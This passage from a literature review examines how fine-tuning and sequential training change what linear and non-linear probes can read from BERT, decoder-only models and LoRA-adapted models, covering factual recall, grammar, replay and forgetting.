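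| Question answering, SQuAD 2 | 10% | 19% |
| Question answering, SQuAD 1 | 6% | 15% |

After fine-tuning for question answering on SQuAD 1, the last layer's score is 79% lower than BERT's, and the whole network's is 56% lower. On the other three sets, the last layer's score falls by 53% to 70% and the whole network's by 25% to 40%. Many facts therefore became unreadable at the last layer but stayed readable in a lower layer. In the SQuAD 1 model, 9 of the whole network's 15 points come from questions that the last layer gets wrong.

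The appendix also covers the two masked-word models, but their scores are inconsistent with the rest of the work. For masked-word training on SQuAD, the appendix gives a T-REx score of 23% for any layer, while the 2021 shares of forgotten and acquired facts imply about 33%. For question answering and ranking, the two versions' scores agree to within about two points. Neither version explains the masked-word mismatch, so the table above omits those models.

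### Lost facts or lost fit?

Pretraining teaches BERT's last layer to predict masked words, which is also the task in LAMA. Question-answering training changes the layer's task, so its hidden states may then suit a word-prediction decoder less well, even if they still carry the facts in some other form. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that part of BERT's high score at the last layer may reflect the match between pretraining and LAMA.

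To check, they measured how well each model predicts ordinary masked words in Wikipedia text. For the models with other objectives, they first retrained the decoder on the last layer.

| Model | Masked-word loss | Facts forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Masked words, SQuAD | 1.76 | 24% |
| Masked words, MS MARCO | 1.93 | 42% |
| Passage ranking, MS MARCO | 2.06 | 35% |
| BERT | 2.12 | – |
| Question answering, SQuAD 2 | 2.78 | 53% |
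| Question answering, SQuAD 1 | 2.93 | 55% |
| Name labelling | 3.76 | – |

A loss of 2.12 means that BERT gives the hidden word a typical probability of about 12%. For the SQuAD 1 question-answering model, the figure is about 5%.

The two masked-word models forgot 24% and 42% of BERT's facts even though they predict ordinary words better than BERT does, so a general loss of fit cannot explain the forgetting. Their LAMA scores also fall below BERT's mainly in the last layers. These results are the best evidence in *BERTnesia* that upper layers lose facts that probes can read, although the mismatch between the two versions leaves the amount uncertain.

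The check is much less conclusive for the question-answering models, which forgot the most. Even with a retrained decoder, their loss is 31% and 38% higher than BERT's, so poor fit could account for part of the 53% and 55% drops in knowledge. The ranking model's result is also less reassuring than it looks, because its retrained decoder was trained on the same collection of Wikipedia text that the test used, while BERT kept its original head.

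Average loss is also a rough measure of factual knowledge, since most hidden words are ordinary ones. The MS MARCO training text joined each query to all its candidate passages. A model could adapt to these long inputs and do worse on a short sentence like "The capital of Germany is ___" without getting worse at word prediction in general. A stronger check would train new linear probes for facts on the model before and after fine-tuning and compare the results, without relying on word prediction.

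### Facts in decoder-only models

Researchers have recently run such probes on decoder-only models, but without repeating the *BERTnesia* comparison. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, probed 70 kinds of fact in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Their probe takes the hidden state at the last token of a name such as "Paris", reduces it to 16 numbers and predicts, say, the continent. They tested it only on names it had not been trained on. They then fine-tuned each model on an arbitrary new relation built on the old one, such as "crab" for every European place and "zebra" for every Asian place, and tested whether the model gave the right animal for places left out of the fine-tuning.

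The more easily a linear probe could read a relation before fine-tuning, the better the new relation generalised. Within each model, the correlation across relations was between 0.87 and 0.92, and still 0.79 to 0.86 after controlling for how well the model could recall the original facts. A model can therefore recall facts that a linear probe reads poorly. But Mehri and Schütze ran their probes only before fine-tuning, chose the best layer for each relation, and gave no layer-by-layer scores.

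Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, examined every layer throughout fine-tuning, but they followed new facts instead of old ones. They taught biomedical and academic facts to six Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, which then recalled at least 97% of them. The models still correctly answered only 5% to 18% of questions that required combining two of the facts. Dai and colleagues then copied the hidden state of the entity in the question from one layer into another and let the model continue from there. With the best pair of layers for each question, accuracy rose to between 18% and 54%. Copying from early or late layers into middle ones helped most.

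Upper layers therefore seem to take up new facts during fine-tuning, which could displace old ones, but Dai and colleagues did not test the old facts. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because a question counts as answered if any pair of source and target layers works. A 36-layer model has 1,296 such pairs, but the control, which copied in the hidden state of an unrelated entity, used only the 36 pairs in which both layers are the same.

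*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a before-and-after comparison of old facts. They compared pretrained Llama and Mistral models with versions trained further to follow instructions. They gave each model pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", copied one hidden state from the true statement into the false one, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "false" towards "true". Repeating this for every layer and token gives a map of which hidden states affect the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps from before and after instruction training correlated at about 0.98 to 0.998. Hidden states from the pretrained model also nearly always worked when copied into the instruction-trained one, though the reverse often failed.

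This suggests that instruction training leaves facts mostly where they were, but it does not measure how many survive. Du and colleagues scaled each map to its own range and set the weaker half of that range to zero, so a model that had lost half its facts could produce the same map if the rest stayed in the same layers. The location can also move. In a related test on three pairs of models, *Moir* (2026) reports that the general pattern survived instruction training, but the peak in Qwen3-8B shifted from layer 8 to layer 14.

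Other recent work shows where facts are readable without showing what fine-tuning removes:

- Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, probed OLMo 2 models for facts about entities that appear only once in the pretraining text. The probes scored 84%, but the models answered only 54% of the questions correctly. The two tests are different, so the gap of 30 points is not a count of hidden facts.
- *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that separates true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, well below the top of the model.
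- *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) covers every layer of fine-tuned models but not of the models they started from.
- Luo and colleagues fitted a probe after every layer of a fine-tuned model, but for the rules of an artificial grammar, and they reported only the best layer's score.

None of these studies counts the same facts at each layer of a decoder-only model before and after fine-tuning. The BERT result may not carry over, because the upper layers of a decoder-only model have a different role. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) identifies two places that matter for recalling a fact: the last token of the subject, in the early to middle layers, and the position of the answer, in the upper layers. Damage to the upper layers might therefore stop a fact from reaching the output while leaving it readable in the lower layers.

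The prompt also affects what probes can read from the upper layers. In *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), linear probes for a factual attribute did much worse in the later layers when the prompt was a question than when it was a sentence to complete. The suggested reason is that a model answering a question may first have to produce a word like "The", so its upper layers prepare that word instead of the fact. The effect was stronger in smaller models. Instruction training changes how a model begins its answers, so it could lower probe scores in the upper layers in the same way, without removing any facts. Probing at the subject's name, as Mehri and Schütze did, should reduce this problem, because the model is not yet producing an answer.

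## Do the upper layers lose grammar as well?

The upper layers often lose grammar too, though how much varies widely. Between 2020 and 2022, six research groups fine-tuned BERT and other encoders and probed them for parts of speech, sentence structure and word order. Some groups found almost no loss, while one found that a model's last layer had lost nearly everything the probe could detect. Most of the variation comes from how long the models trained, what they trained on and which probes the researchers used. In the experiments below, each model trained on only one task after pretraining.

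### Small losses in BERT as a whole

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned BERT on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), answering questions (SQuAD), and working out which word each word in a sentence depends on (dependency parsing). They then trained new probes, which were small neural networks, to label words and phrases. The table gives the probes' F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and wrong labels, and how much it changed.

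| Property | BERT | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing | BERT with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −13.6 |
| Type of phrase | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 | −12.9 |
| Dependency between words | 95.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 | −18.2 |
| Semantic role (who did what to whom) | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 | −15.0 |
| Relation between two things named | 79.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 | −40.5 |

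Repeated fine-tuning runs differed by about 0.7 points, so many of these changes could be due to chance. Merchant and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning does not cause catastrophic forgetting of grammar. However, the table has one score per model rather than one per layer, so it cannot show what happened near the output.

A second kind of probe covered every layer and tested whether distances between hidden states, after a linear transformation, match the distances between words in the sentence's grammatical tree. Scores fell slightly after fine-tuning on MNLI and SQuAD, mainly at the final layer, but rose from layer 5 upwards after training on parsing.

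Merchant and colleagues also measured drift, using a similarity score that serves the same purpose as CKA. On Wikipedia sentences, the second-to-last layer of the MNLI model still scored 0.84 against the original. The SQuAD model stayed close to the original up to layer 7 and then diverged steeply. Both models drifted much more on text from their own fine-tuning datasets. Probe sets usually consist of ordinary sentences, so they may understate how much a model's representations change on text like its fine-tuning data.

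### Larger losses near the output

Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, found much larger losses by training a linear probe at each layer. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa (a version of BERT with more pretraining) and XLNet (which learns to predict words in shuffled orders) on six tasks. For most tasks, probes for parts of speech in BERT were as accurate as before fine-tuning up to layer 9, then declined by varying amounts. In RoBERTa and XLNet the decline began around layer 5, and accuracy eventually fell by more than 35% in RoBERTa and more than 70% in XLNet.

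Falls this large probably reflect lost information about the words themselves, as well as lost grammar. Merchant and colleagues could predict parts of speech with an F1 of 88.5 from BERT's initial token vectors, which contain no context. If a probe does far worse than that, the hidden states probably no longer make clear which word they belong to. The tasks all required a single judgement about a sentence or a pair of sentences, so the upper layers had little need to keep the individual words distinct.

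Durrani and colleagues describe linguistic knowledge as moving to the lower layers, because after fine-tuning more of the hidden-state values most useful to the probe came from those layers. But they always counted a fixed share of top-ranked values, so a loss in the upper layers would by itself move lower-layer values up the ranking. No layer of the fine-tuned RoBERTa and XLNet models matched the original models' performance, although the shortfall was under 2%. It seems more likely that the lower layers kept the knowledge they already had.

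Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, probed whole sentences instead of words. They trained one of their linear probes to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Its input was either the hidden state of the first token, a marker that stands for the whole sentence, or the average of the hidden states of all tokens. The table shows the change in the probe's accuracy, in percentage points, after fine-tuning on SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative.

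| Model | First token, layers 0–6 | First token, layers 7–12 | Average, layers 0–6 | Average, layers 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −1.0 | −4.6 | −0.4 | −3.2 |
| RoBERTa | −2.4 | −7.2 | −0.2 | −4.9 |
| ALBERT | −1.9 | −5.2 | −0.7 | −2.7 |

ALBERT's upper layers lost more than its lower ones, even though every layer uses the same weights and fine-tuning therefore cannot have changed the upper layers' weights more.

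Word order is a poor test of whether the lower layers forget, though. In a later study of BERT, a word-order probe at layer 2 scored only 53.6% before fine-tuning, where guessing gives 50%. The lowest layers therefore had almost no word-order information to forget, as with the facts in *BERTnesia*. Probes can read parts of speech from the lowest layers up, so the results of Durrani and colleagues are better evidence that the lower layers keep grammar.

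### More training removes more

That later study was by Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*. They fine-tuned BERT on five datasets of very different sizes, then repeated the experiment with smaller samples. These are their results for word order, with changes in percentage points:

| Fine-tuning task | Examples | Layer 2 | Layer 7 | Layer 12 | Layer 12 with 7,000 examples |
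|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy of original BERT) | – | 53.6% | 75.9% | 83.2% | – |
| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | 364,000 | +1.9 | −12.6 | −29.1 | −5.7 |
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 393,000 | −2.0 | −7.9 | −19.5 | −8.8 |
| SST-2: is a review positive? | 67,000 | −0.7 | −2.3 | −5.8 | −4.9 |
| CoLA: is a sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | −0.5 | +1.8 | +6.2 | +6.1 |
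| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 3,600 | −1.1 | −0.5 | −3.9 | – |

After the model was trained on all of QQP, the probe at layer 12 scored 54.1%, barely better than guessing. When the model was trained on 7,000 examples, the probe still scored 77.5%. Layer 7, in the middle of the network, also lost 12.6 points.

Training on a larger dataset involves both more varied examples and more weight updates. To separate the two effects, Mehrafarin and colleagues trained one model on all of QQP once and another on 7,000 examples repeated until it had made the same number of updates. At layer 12, both models scored about 73% on word order, within 0.1 points of each other. Five passes over the full dataset lowered the score to 54%. The number of updates therefore matters much more than the variety of the examples. This makes it more plausible that the longer training on MS MARCO caused some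 of the extra forgetting in *BERTnesia*.

Dataset size may also explain a pattern that Durrani and colleagues attributed to the tasks themselves. They found that the upper layers kept grammar after fine-tuning on RTE, MRPC and a sentence-similarity task, but lost it after SST-2, MNLI and a question-answering task. They suggested that the first three tasks rely more on grammar. But in both RTE and MNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. RTE has about 2,500 training examples and MNLI has 393,000, so the amount of training seems a better explanation for the difference between those two.

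The results for MNLI also show how much the choice of probe matters. Merchant and colleagues found that MNLI training lowered BERT's score on parts of speech by 0.2 points, while Mehrafarin and colleagues found that it lowered the score on word order at layer 12 by 19.5 points. Both results can be correct, since the training settings and almost everything about the probes differed. Merchant and colleagues used non-linear probes on individual words and phrases, and a word's part of speech is often clear from the word alone. Mehrafarin and colleagues used a linear probe on the layer that changes most, and tested for a property of the whole sentence that can't be identified from any single word.

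### Related tasks preserve more

The task still matters when the amount of data is equal. With about 7,000 examples each, fine-tuning on CoLA raised the word-order score at layer 12 by 6.1 points, and fine-tuning on MNLI lowered it by 8.8. This is unsurprising, because CoLA trains a model to detect ungrammatical sentences, and swapping two words usually makes a sentence ungrammatical.

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, tested the effect of related and conflicting tasks more directly. They probed BERT's last layer for the function of each preposition, such as marking a place or a time. Before fine-tuning, the probe, a small neural network, identified the function 87.8% of the time. Training BERT on a closely related preposition task raised this to 88.5%, and training it to label parts of speech lowered it to 83.2%. Part-of-speech labelling puts all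 prepositions in one category, so training on it favours similar hidden states for all of them. Consistent with this explanation, the distance from each of the 40 preposition functions to the nearest other function shrank.

Zhou and Srikumar also argue that fine-tuning does not change the higher layers arbitrarily. They measured the distances between groups of hidden states with different labels, and even in the higher layers the distances before and after fine-tuning had a correlation above 0.5. However, the labels came from the task the model was being fine-tuned on, so the correlation shows that the model built on an arrangement it already had, but not that information irrelevant to the task survived.

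In *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on ten tasks with similar amounts of data. Each task was to decide whether an English sentence came from an Italian speaker or a speaker of one other language. They probed the model for 68 features, including sentence length, verb tenses and the depth of the grammatical tree, and scored each probe by the correlation between its predictions and the true values. After fine-tuning, the probes predicted most features less well, especially from the higher layers. For variety of vocabulary, the correlation at the last layer fell by 0.08 after the Korean–Italian task and by 0.20 after the Spanish–Italian one.

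Miaschi and colleagues suggest that telling similar languages apart requires more task-specific information, which displaces general knowledge. The difficulty of the task may also contribute, since a model that keeps making errors keeps receiving large updates, and the Spanish–Italian model was right only 70% of the time, against 86% for Korean–Italian. Only about a quarter of the drops in the Spanish–Italian model were statistically significant, and hardly any in the Korean–Italian one, so counting the features that dropped may overstate the losses.

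### Where in the sentence the probe looks

Miaschi and colleagues probed only the first token, so they could not tell whether a feature had disappeared from the sentence's other hidden states. Mosbach and colleagues found that this choice can change the result. After CoLA training, word-order accuracy in BERT's upper layers rose by 4.7 points when they probed the first token, but only 1.5 when they probed the average of all tokens. In RoBERTa's last three layers, the first token's attention had spread over more of the sentence. Much of the apparent gain therefore probably came from information that other tokens already held.

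Averaging can also make changes look larger. After SST-2 training, a probe for whether two clauses had swapped places lost 0.6 points in RoBERTa's upper layers when it used the first token, but 3.8 when it used the average. The probe had scored poorly with the first token from the start, so that score had less room to fall. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that all these losses may mean only that the information became harder to extract with a linear probe.

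### Decoder-only models

Recent work on decoder-only models only partly tests these findings. In *Every Part Has Its Role*, Iyer and Shani (2026) continued training Llama-3-8B on scientific abstracts, news and YouTube comments, and used linear probes to tell nouns, verbs and adjectives apart. The upper layers changed without losing grammar. With ordinary text, probe accuracy barely changed at the lowest layers and rose by 1.5 points at layer 32, the last. The CKA score between the old and new hidden states at that layer was about 0.80, which indicates clear drift. But the models were still learning to predict the next word, as in pretraining, and each run took only about 13 minutes on five GPUs. Longer training on a different objective could have a very different effect.

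Instruction training seems to do more damage. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) compared five pretrained models with their instruction-trained versions. The probes predicted who leaves in sentences like "John promised Mary to leave" and "John told Mary to leave". The highest probe score across layers fell in four of the five pairs, for example from 94% to 83% in Qwen3-0.6B and from 96% to 75% in Llama-3.2-3B. In the fifth, Gemma-4 E4B, it rose from 60% to 67%.

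No layer kept the original best score, so these declines do not fit the pattern of intact lower layers beneath damaged upper ones. In the Qwen3 models, accuracy also stayed high through the final layers. But the test had only 48 sentences, so the fall in Qwen3-0.6B amounts to five of them. In most of the models, the probes relied on recognising particular verbs such as "promise", and did much worse on verbs they had not seen. The declines could therefore mean that the verbs became harder to identify, not that the models lost the grammatical rule.

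Even a reliable drop in probe accuracy may be weak evidence of how well a model handles grammar. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) examined 32 open-weight models and found that probe scores for syntax did not predict how well the models did on tests of specific grammatical rules.

### Does grammar survive better than facts?

Fine-tuning BERT on SQuAD question answering appears to damage factual knowledge far more than grammar, though the comparison is rough. *BERTnesia* reports that it reduced the last layer's score on the largest set of facts by 79%. Merchant and colleagues found that it lowered the score on any grammatical property by at most 2.9 points, and Mosbach and colleagues found that word-order accuracy in the upper layers fell by less than two points.

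The tests are too different to support that conclusion, however. The fact decoders chose from BERT's whole vocabulary and never trained on the questions, while a grammar probe chooses from a few dozen labels at most, after training on many examples of the property it measures. A slight loss of precision in the hidden states would therefore hurt the fact decoders much more. Grammar probes can also relearn general patterns from their training data, but training on other people's birthplaces would not teach a decoder where Eyolf Kleven was born. And grammar does not always survive, since fine-tuning on QQP removed almost 90% of the last layer's above-chance accuracy on word order.

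There are still good reasons to expect some difference between grammar and facts. A model can work out a sentence's grammar from the words in front of it, but it has to supply a missing fact from its weights. The two also tend to be readable at different depths. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of 56 probing studies of syntax, reports that probes most often do best in the middle layers. BERT's facts become readable mainly in the upper layers, where fine-tuning changes the hidden states most. Facts might therefore be lost more because of where they appear in the network, rather than because they are facts. None of these groups tested this, which would require probing the same fine-tuned models for both, layer by layer, using the same kind of probe and properties that were equally easy to read before fine-tuning.

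## What happens when several tasks follow one another?

The BERT models in the previous section trained on only one task after pretraining. A model that trains on several tasks in turn can also forget the earlier ones. Its answers suggest that it forgets nearly everything about them, but fresh probes suggest a much smaller loss. *Pretrained Language Model in Continual Learning* (Wu, Caccia and colleagues, 2022) split CLINC150, a dataset of user requests labelled with 150 different purposes, into tasks of ten purposes each. After training on the tasks in turn, BERT got 15% of the test requests right, compared with 96% when it trained on all of them together.

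### What the last layer keeps

In *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?*, Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023) trained BERT on five datasets in four different orders. The tasks were to sort news stories into four topics (AGNews), encyclopedia entries into 14 categories (DBPedia), and questions into ten topics (Yahoo), and to predict review ratings on the same five-point scale (Amazon and Yelp). Each dataset has 115,000 training examples. A single output head covered all 33 classes, using only the first token's final hidden state.

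Tao and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 5,000 examples and, at each one, trained a new linear probe for each dataset on its full training set. At the end of the four sequences, the probes' average accuracy was between 75.2% and 76.8%, not far below the 78.9% of a model trained on all five datasets together. The model's own head did far worse in an earlier experiment by Cyprien de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, where its accuracy on the first task fell almost to zero.

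The probes and the head both used the hidden state after layer 12, so the probes' scores are evidence that the top layer keeps information about earlier tasks. The table gives the scores from an appendix, where the averages differ from those above by up to 0.8 points. The numbers in brackets show when BERT learned each dataset.

| Dataset | BERT before fine-tuning | BERT trained on this dataset only | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
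|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 80.0% | 94.5% | 92.0% (2nd) | 91.5% (3rd) | 94.3% (5th) | 90.9% (1st) |
| Amazon | 42.3% | 62.4% | 56.8% (4th) | 61.8% (4th) | 59.1% (3rd) | 59.6% (3rd) |
| DBPedia | 86.6% | 99.3% | 99.1% (3rd) | 99.0% (1st) | 98.7% (4th) | 99.3% (5th) |
| Yahoo | 51.2% | 75.1% | 75.2% (5th) | 64.4% (2nd) | 67.5% (2nd) | 73.8% (4th) |
| Yelp | 43.4% | 62.8% | 56.4% (1st) | 63.0% (5th) | 57.0% (1st) | 60.2% (2nd) |

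Probes on the original BERT averaged 60.7%, and fine-tuning on each dataset separately raised the average to 78.8%. Only this gain of about 18 points can count as memory of the tasks. Between 81% and 89% of it remained after training on the tasks in sequence.

That average includes the last dataset in each sequence, which BERT had no chance to forget. Retention varied widely among the earlier ones. The top layer kept 98% of its gain on DBPedia after four more tasks, and 75% of its gain on AGNews. In the second order, it kept only 55% of its gain on Yahoo. It kept about 70% on Yelp when that dataset came first, but BERT later trained on Amazon reviews, which have the same labels.

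Even these figures may overstate how much BERT retained. Pretraining does not prepare the first token's hidden state for classifying texts by topic or sentiment, so fine-tuning on any one of these datasets might make it easier for a probe to classify texts from the others. A stricter baseline would be a BERT model fine-tuned on the other four datasets but never on the one being probed.

Model size also mattered. BERT-tiny, the smallest of the 11 models that Tao and colleagues tested, kept 46% to 57% of its gain. GPT-2, a decoder-only model, kept 72% to 87%. Its gain was only about nine points, however, because its hidden states were easier to read from the start.

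The pattern was similar when Tao and colleagues trained BERT on four question-answering datasets one after another, for 15,000 steps each. The original head kept some accuracy on earlier datasets because all four need the same kind of output, the start and end of an answer in a passage. Fresh probes still did much better than the head.

### Why the old head fails

Tao and colleagues explain the gap between probe and head by distinguishing forgetting within a task from forgetting across tasks. Classes within one task stay apart, but hidden states from different tasks come to overlap. When they trained BERT on AGNews and then on 30,000 Amazon reviews, a two-dimensional map showed the hidden states of news stories moving into the area occupied by those of reviews. The head then misclassifies news stories as reviews. A probe for AGNews cannot make that error because its only possible outputs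 are the four news topics.

They also tested whether the news stories kept their positions relative to one another. For each topic, they found the narrowest cone from the origin that contained at least 95% of the hidden states. A hidden state h lies inside the cone if

h · c / (‖h‖ ‖c‖) ≥ δ

where c is the cone's central axis and δ sets its width. If two stories were neighbours before the Amazon training, they tended to lie at similar angles to the axis afterwards. The correlation was between 0.72 and 0.84 for three topics, and about 0.5 for the fourth. But this test compares stories on the same topic, so the probe scores are better evidence that the topics stayed apart.

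### What replay changes

Tao and colleagues stored 1% of the examples for replay. In their standard setting, they trained BERT on 100 of these again after every 10,000 new examples. Each round of replay takes only about four weight updates, yet this restores much of the head's accuracy on old tasks.

Replay works mainly by moving the hidden states. In the AGNews and Amazon experiment, the head's weights barely changed during replay. The hidden states of news stories rotated back towards the head's weights for their topics, while the hidden states of reviews moved slightly away from the weights for their classes. Both shifts became smaller with each round of replay.

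Replay helped fresh probes much less. Their accuracy was only slightly lower when replay was rare or absent, similar to what Davari and colleagues found in image networks. Replay therefore mostly restores the match between the hidden states and the head.

### Longer sequences and more methods

Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2023), in *Learn or Recall?*, tested more than 20 training methods on encoders and decoder-only models with 19 million to 1.21 billion parameters. In one experiment, decoder-only models learned CLINC150 as a sequence of 15 tasks. The models' own accuracy fell from about 98% to 10%, not much better than the 6.7% they would score by getting only the latest task right. The accuracy of newly trained linear probes hardly fell after the second task.

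These probes covered all 150 purposes at once, so overlap between tasks could have lowered their accuracy. For Pythia-410M, a decoder-only model, accuracy was still 91.1% after the whole sequence. At least in that model, hidden states from different tasks were still easy to separate, so two-dimensional maps like the one Tao and colleagues used may exaggerate the overlap.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the head, and their freezing experiments support this. They trained Pythia-410M with a head that compares only the directions of vectors. The table shows the model's final accuracy on CLINC150.

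| Frozen during later tasks | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0% |
| All layers | 6.1% |
| The head's weights for old classes | 64.3% |
| Both | 62.7% |

Freezing the layers alone did not help, but freezing the head's old weights helped a great deal, even while the layers kept changing. Drift in the hidden states therefore cannot be the main cause of the collapse. The pattern was similar on four other datasets, but the gains were smaller. On FewRel, where the model identifies the relation between two things named in a sentence, freezing the old weights raised accuracy from 11% to 33%. A fresh probe reached 77%, though it trained on examples from every task at once.

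The steady probe scores on CLINC150 are weak evidence that the model remembers the tasks, because there was almost no learned improvement to forget. A probe on Pythia-410M scored 91.05% before any fine-tuning and 91.08% after all 15 tasks. On FewRel, probe accuracy rose from 52% to 77% over the sequence, but Zheng and colleagues attribute most such gains to a general adaptation from word prediction to classification, which happens early in the sequence. A high final score may therefore reflect this adaptation rather than memory of each task.

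Zheng and colleagues also ran the sequences on Pythia models from different stages of pretraining. On CLINC150, even a model that started from random weights had high probe accuracy at the end, but on FewRel pretraining made a considerable difference. They conclude that the transformer architecture itself helps prevent forgetting. Another possible explanation is that the purpose of a short request is often clear from its words, which a probe can learn to recognise without much help from the model.

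The choice of probe may also explain why Wu and colleagues found more forgetting. They averaged the hidden states of each class at every layer of BERT and assigned each test item to the class with the nearest average. Both Zheng and colleagues and *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describe the result as catastrophic forgetting in the top and middle layers. But Zheng and colleagues found that probes based on class averages performed worse than linear probes. Hidden states tend to point in similar directions, so the averages of different classes lie close together. Wu and colleagues' probe may therefore have missed information that a linear probe could have been used to extract.

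### Sequences of unlike tasks

Probes for grammar give a less favourable result. In *Investigating Forgetting in Pre-Trained Representations Through Continual Learning*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned four encoders on sequences of four or six tasks. After each task, they trained small non-linear probes for four grammatical properties of sentences (such as word order) and three related to meaning (such as tense). The table shows the average fall in last-layer accuracy across all stages of training, as a share of the original model's accuracy. The ranges cover six task orders.

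| Model | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3% to 7% | −1% to 2% |
| DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) | 13% to 19% | 9% to 11% |
| ALBERT | 12% to 22% | 7% to 13% |
| RoBERTa | 17% to 20% | 8% to 11% |

In BERT, most of the change was in layers 6 to 12. In one sequence, probe performance fell over the first three tasks (Yahoo, Yelp and MNLI), then training on the fourth, CoLA, restored much of the lost grammatical information. Probes for word order and the depth of the grammatical tree even did better than on the original BERT. When CoLA came first, all seven properties became easier for probes to detect in the upper layers, then harder as the other tasks followed.

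Luo, Yang and colleagues also tracked how well probes performed on the first task. After BERT was fine-tuned on Yahoo and then Yelp, probes for Yahoo's topics still did better than on the original BERT. After further fine-tuning on CoLA they did worse, so the model had lost everything it gained from Yahoo and some of what it had before. Fine-tuning in the reverse order did less damage. Probes for CoLA, now the first task, still did better at the end than on the original BERT.

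These results are compatible with those of Tao and colleagues, whose five tasks all involved judging the topic, category or sentiment of a text. Information that helps with one of these tasks is likely to help with another. CoLA requires a model to judge grammar whatever the topic, so training on it does little to preserve the distinctions between topics in the upper layers. The upper layers may retain an earlier task best when later tasks need similar information. Similarly, Mehrafarin and colleagues found that BERT retained information about word order best after fine-tuning on CoLA.

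Losing grammatical information had little effect on BERT's ability to learn new tasks. The sequentially trained BERT scored on average less than one percentage point lower on tasks it had just learned than a BERT trained on each task separately. ALBERT had the largest average shortfall of any model, at 3.3 points.

Across six task orders, BERT's average final accuracy on all tasks was between 43% and 58% without replay, and between 65% and 69% when it also trained on stored examples from earlier tasks. However, performance on probes for grammar and meaning fell more with replay than without, possibly because replay adds further training on tasks that do not need this information. Combining replay with a penalty for changing the model's old outputs on the stored examples gave the best accuracy and preserved more grammatical information than replay alone.

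### Low-rank adaptation

Many developers now fine-tune models without changing the original weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

B and A are thin matrices. In BERT, W has 768 × 768 weights, or about 590,000. With a rank of 8, B is 768 × 8 and A is 8 × 768, so training adjusts only about 12,000 numbers for each W.

Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, compared LoRA with ordinary fine-tuning on a sequence of four tasks: RTE, MRPC, CoLA and SST-2. Pandey trained BERT for three passes over each dataset, cut SST-2 to 2,000 examples, and ran both methods with the same five random seeds. The table gives behavioural forgetting, averaged over the first three tasks.

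| | Ordinary fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Average forgetting | 19.9 points | 0.6 points |
| Final average accuracy | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| Implied accuracy just after learning each task | about 79% | about 60% |

The last row, which adds the forgotten points back to the final accuracy, suggests that the LoRA models forgot little because they had learned little. A model that always gave the more common answer would also score about 60% on average across these four validation sets.

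Results from a longer sequence support the same conclusion. When Pandey added two more tasks, LoRA's average forgetting rose to only 5.6 points, but accuracy on MRPC fell by 36 to 37 points. The two sentences mean the same thing in about 68% of MRPC's validation pairs, so a model that switched from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" would lose about 37 points. Pandey acknowledges that LoRA sacrifices accuracy and that large losses on single tasks don't show in the average, but still concludes that LoRA greatly reduces forgetting. Testing that conclusion would require LoRA models that first learned the tasks as well as the ordinary models did.

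Pandey also froze different parts of BERT, using three seeds for each version.

| What could change, besides the output head | Average forgetting |
|---|---|
| Layers 11 and 12 | 14.8 points |
| Layer 12 | 13.2 points |
| Layer 12 without its attention part | 5.2 points |
| LoRA corrections in all layers | 2.6 points |
| No layers | 3.1 points |

Training only the top layer was enough to cause a lot of behavioural forgetting. Pandey did not test training only a lower layer, so the table cannot show whether this effect is specific to the top layer. The more restricted versions may also have learned less to begin with.

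The evidence about the final layer comes from companion experiments on GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Pandey averaged the hidden states for each task and measured the cosine similarity between the averages, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA gave similar results in most layers. Similarity dropped most clearly at the final layer after ordinary fine-tuning, to 0.990, compared with 0.997 for LoRA.

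Pandey takes higher similarity as a sign that the model has kept features the tasks share. But, like CKA, this measure cannot show whether information has been lost. It also rises when tasks overlap, and Tao and colleagues see such overlap as the cause of forgetting in the head. The two methods also differ by only 0.007 at the final layer. In Pandey's other GPT-2 experiments, similarity after ordinary fine-tuning ranged from 0.85 to 0.99, so the set-up seems to matter much more than the choice of method.

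### How much do larger models forget?

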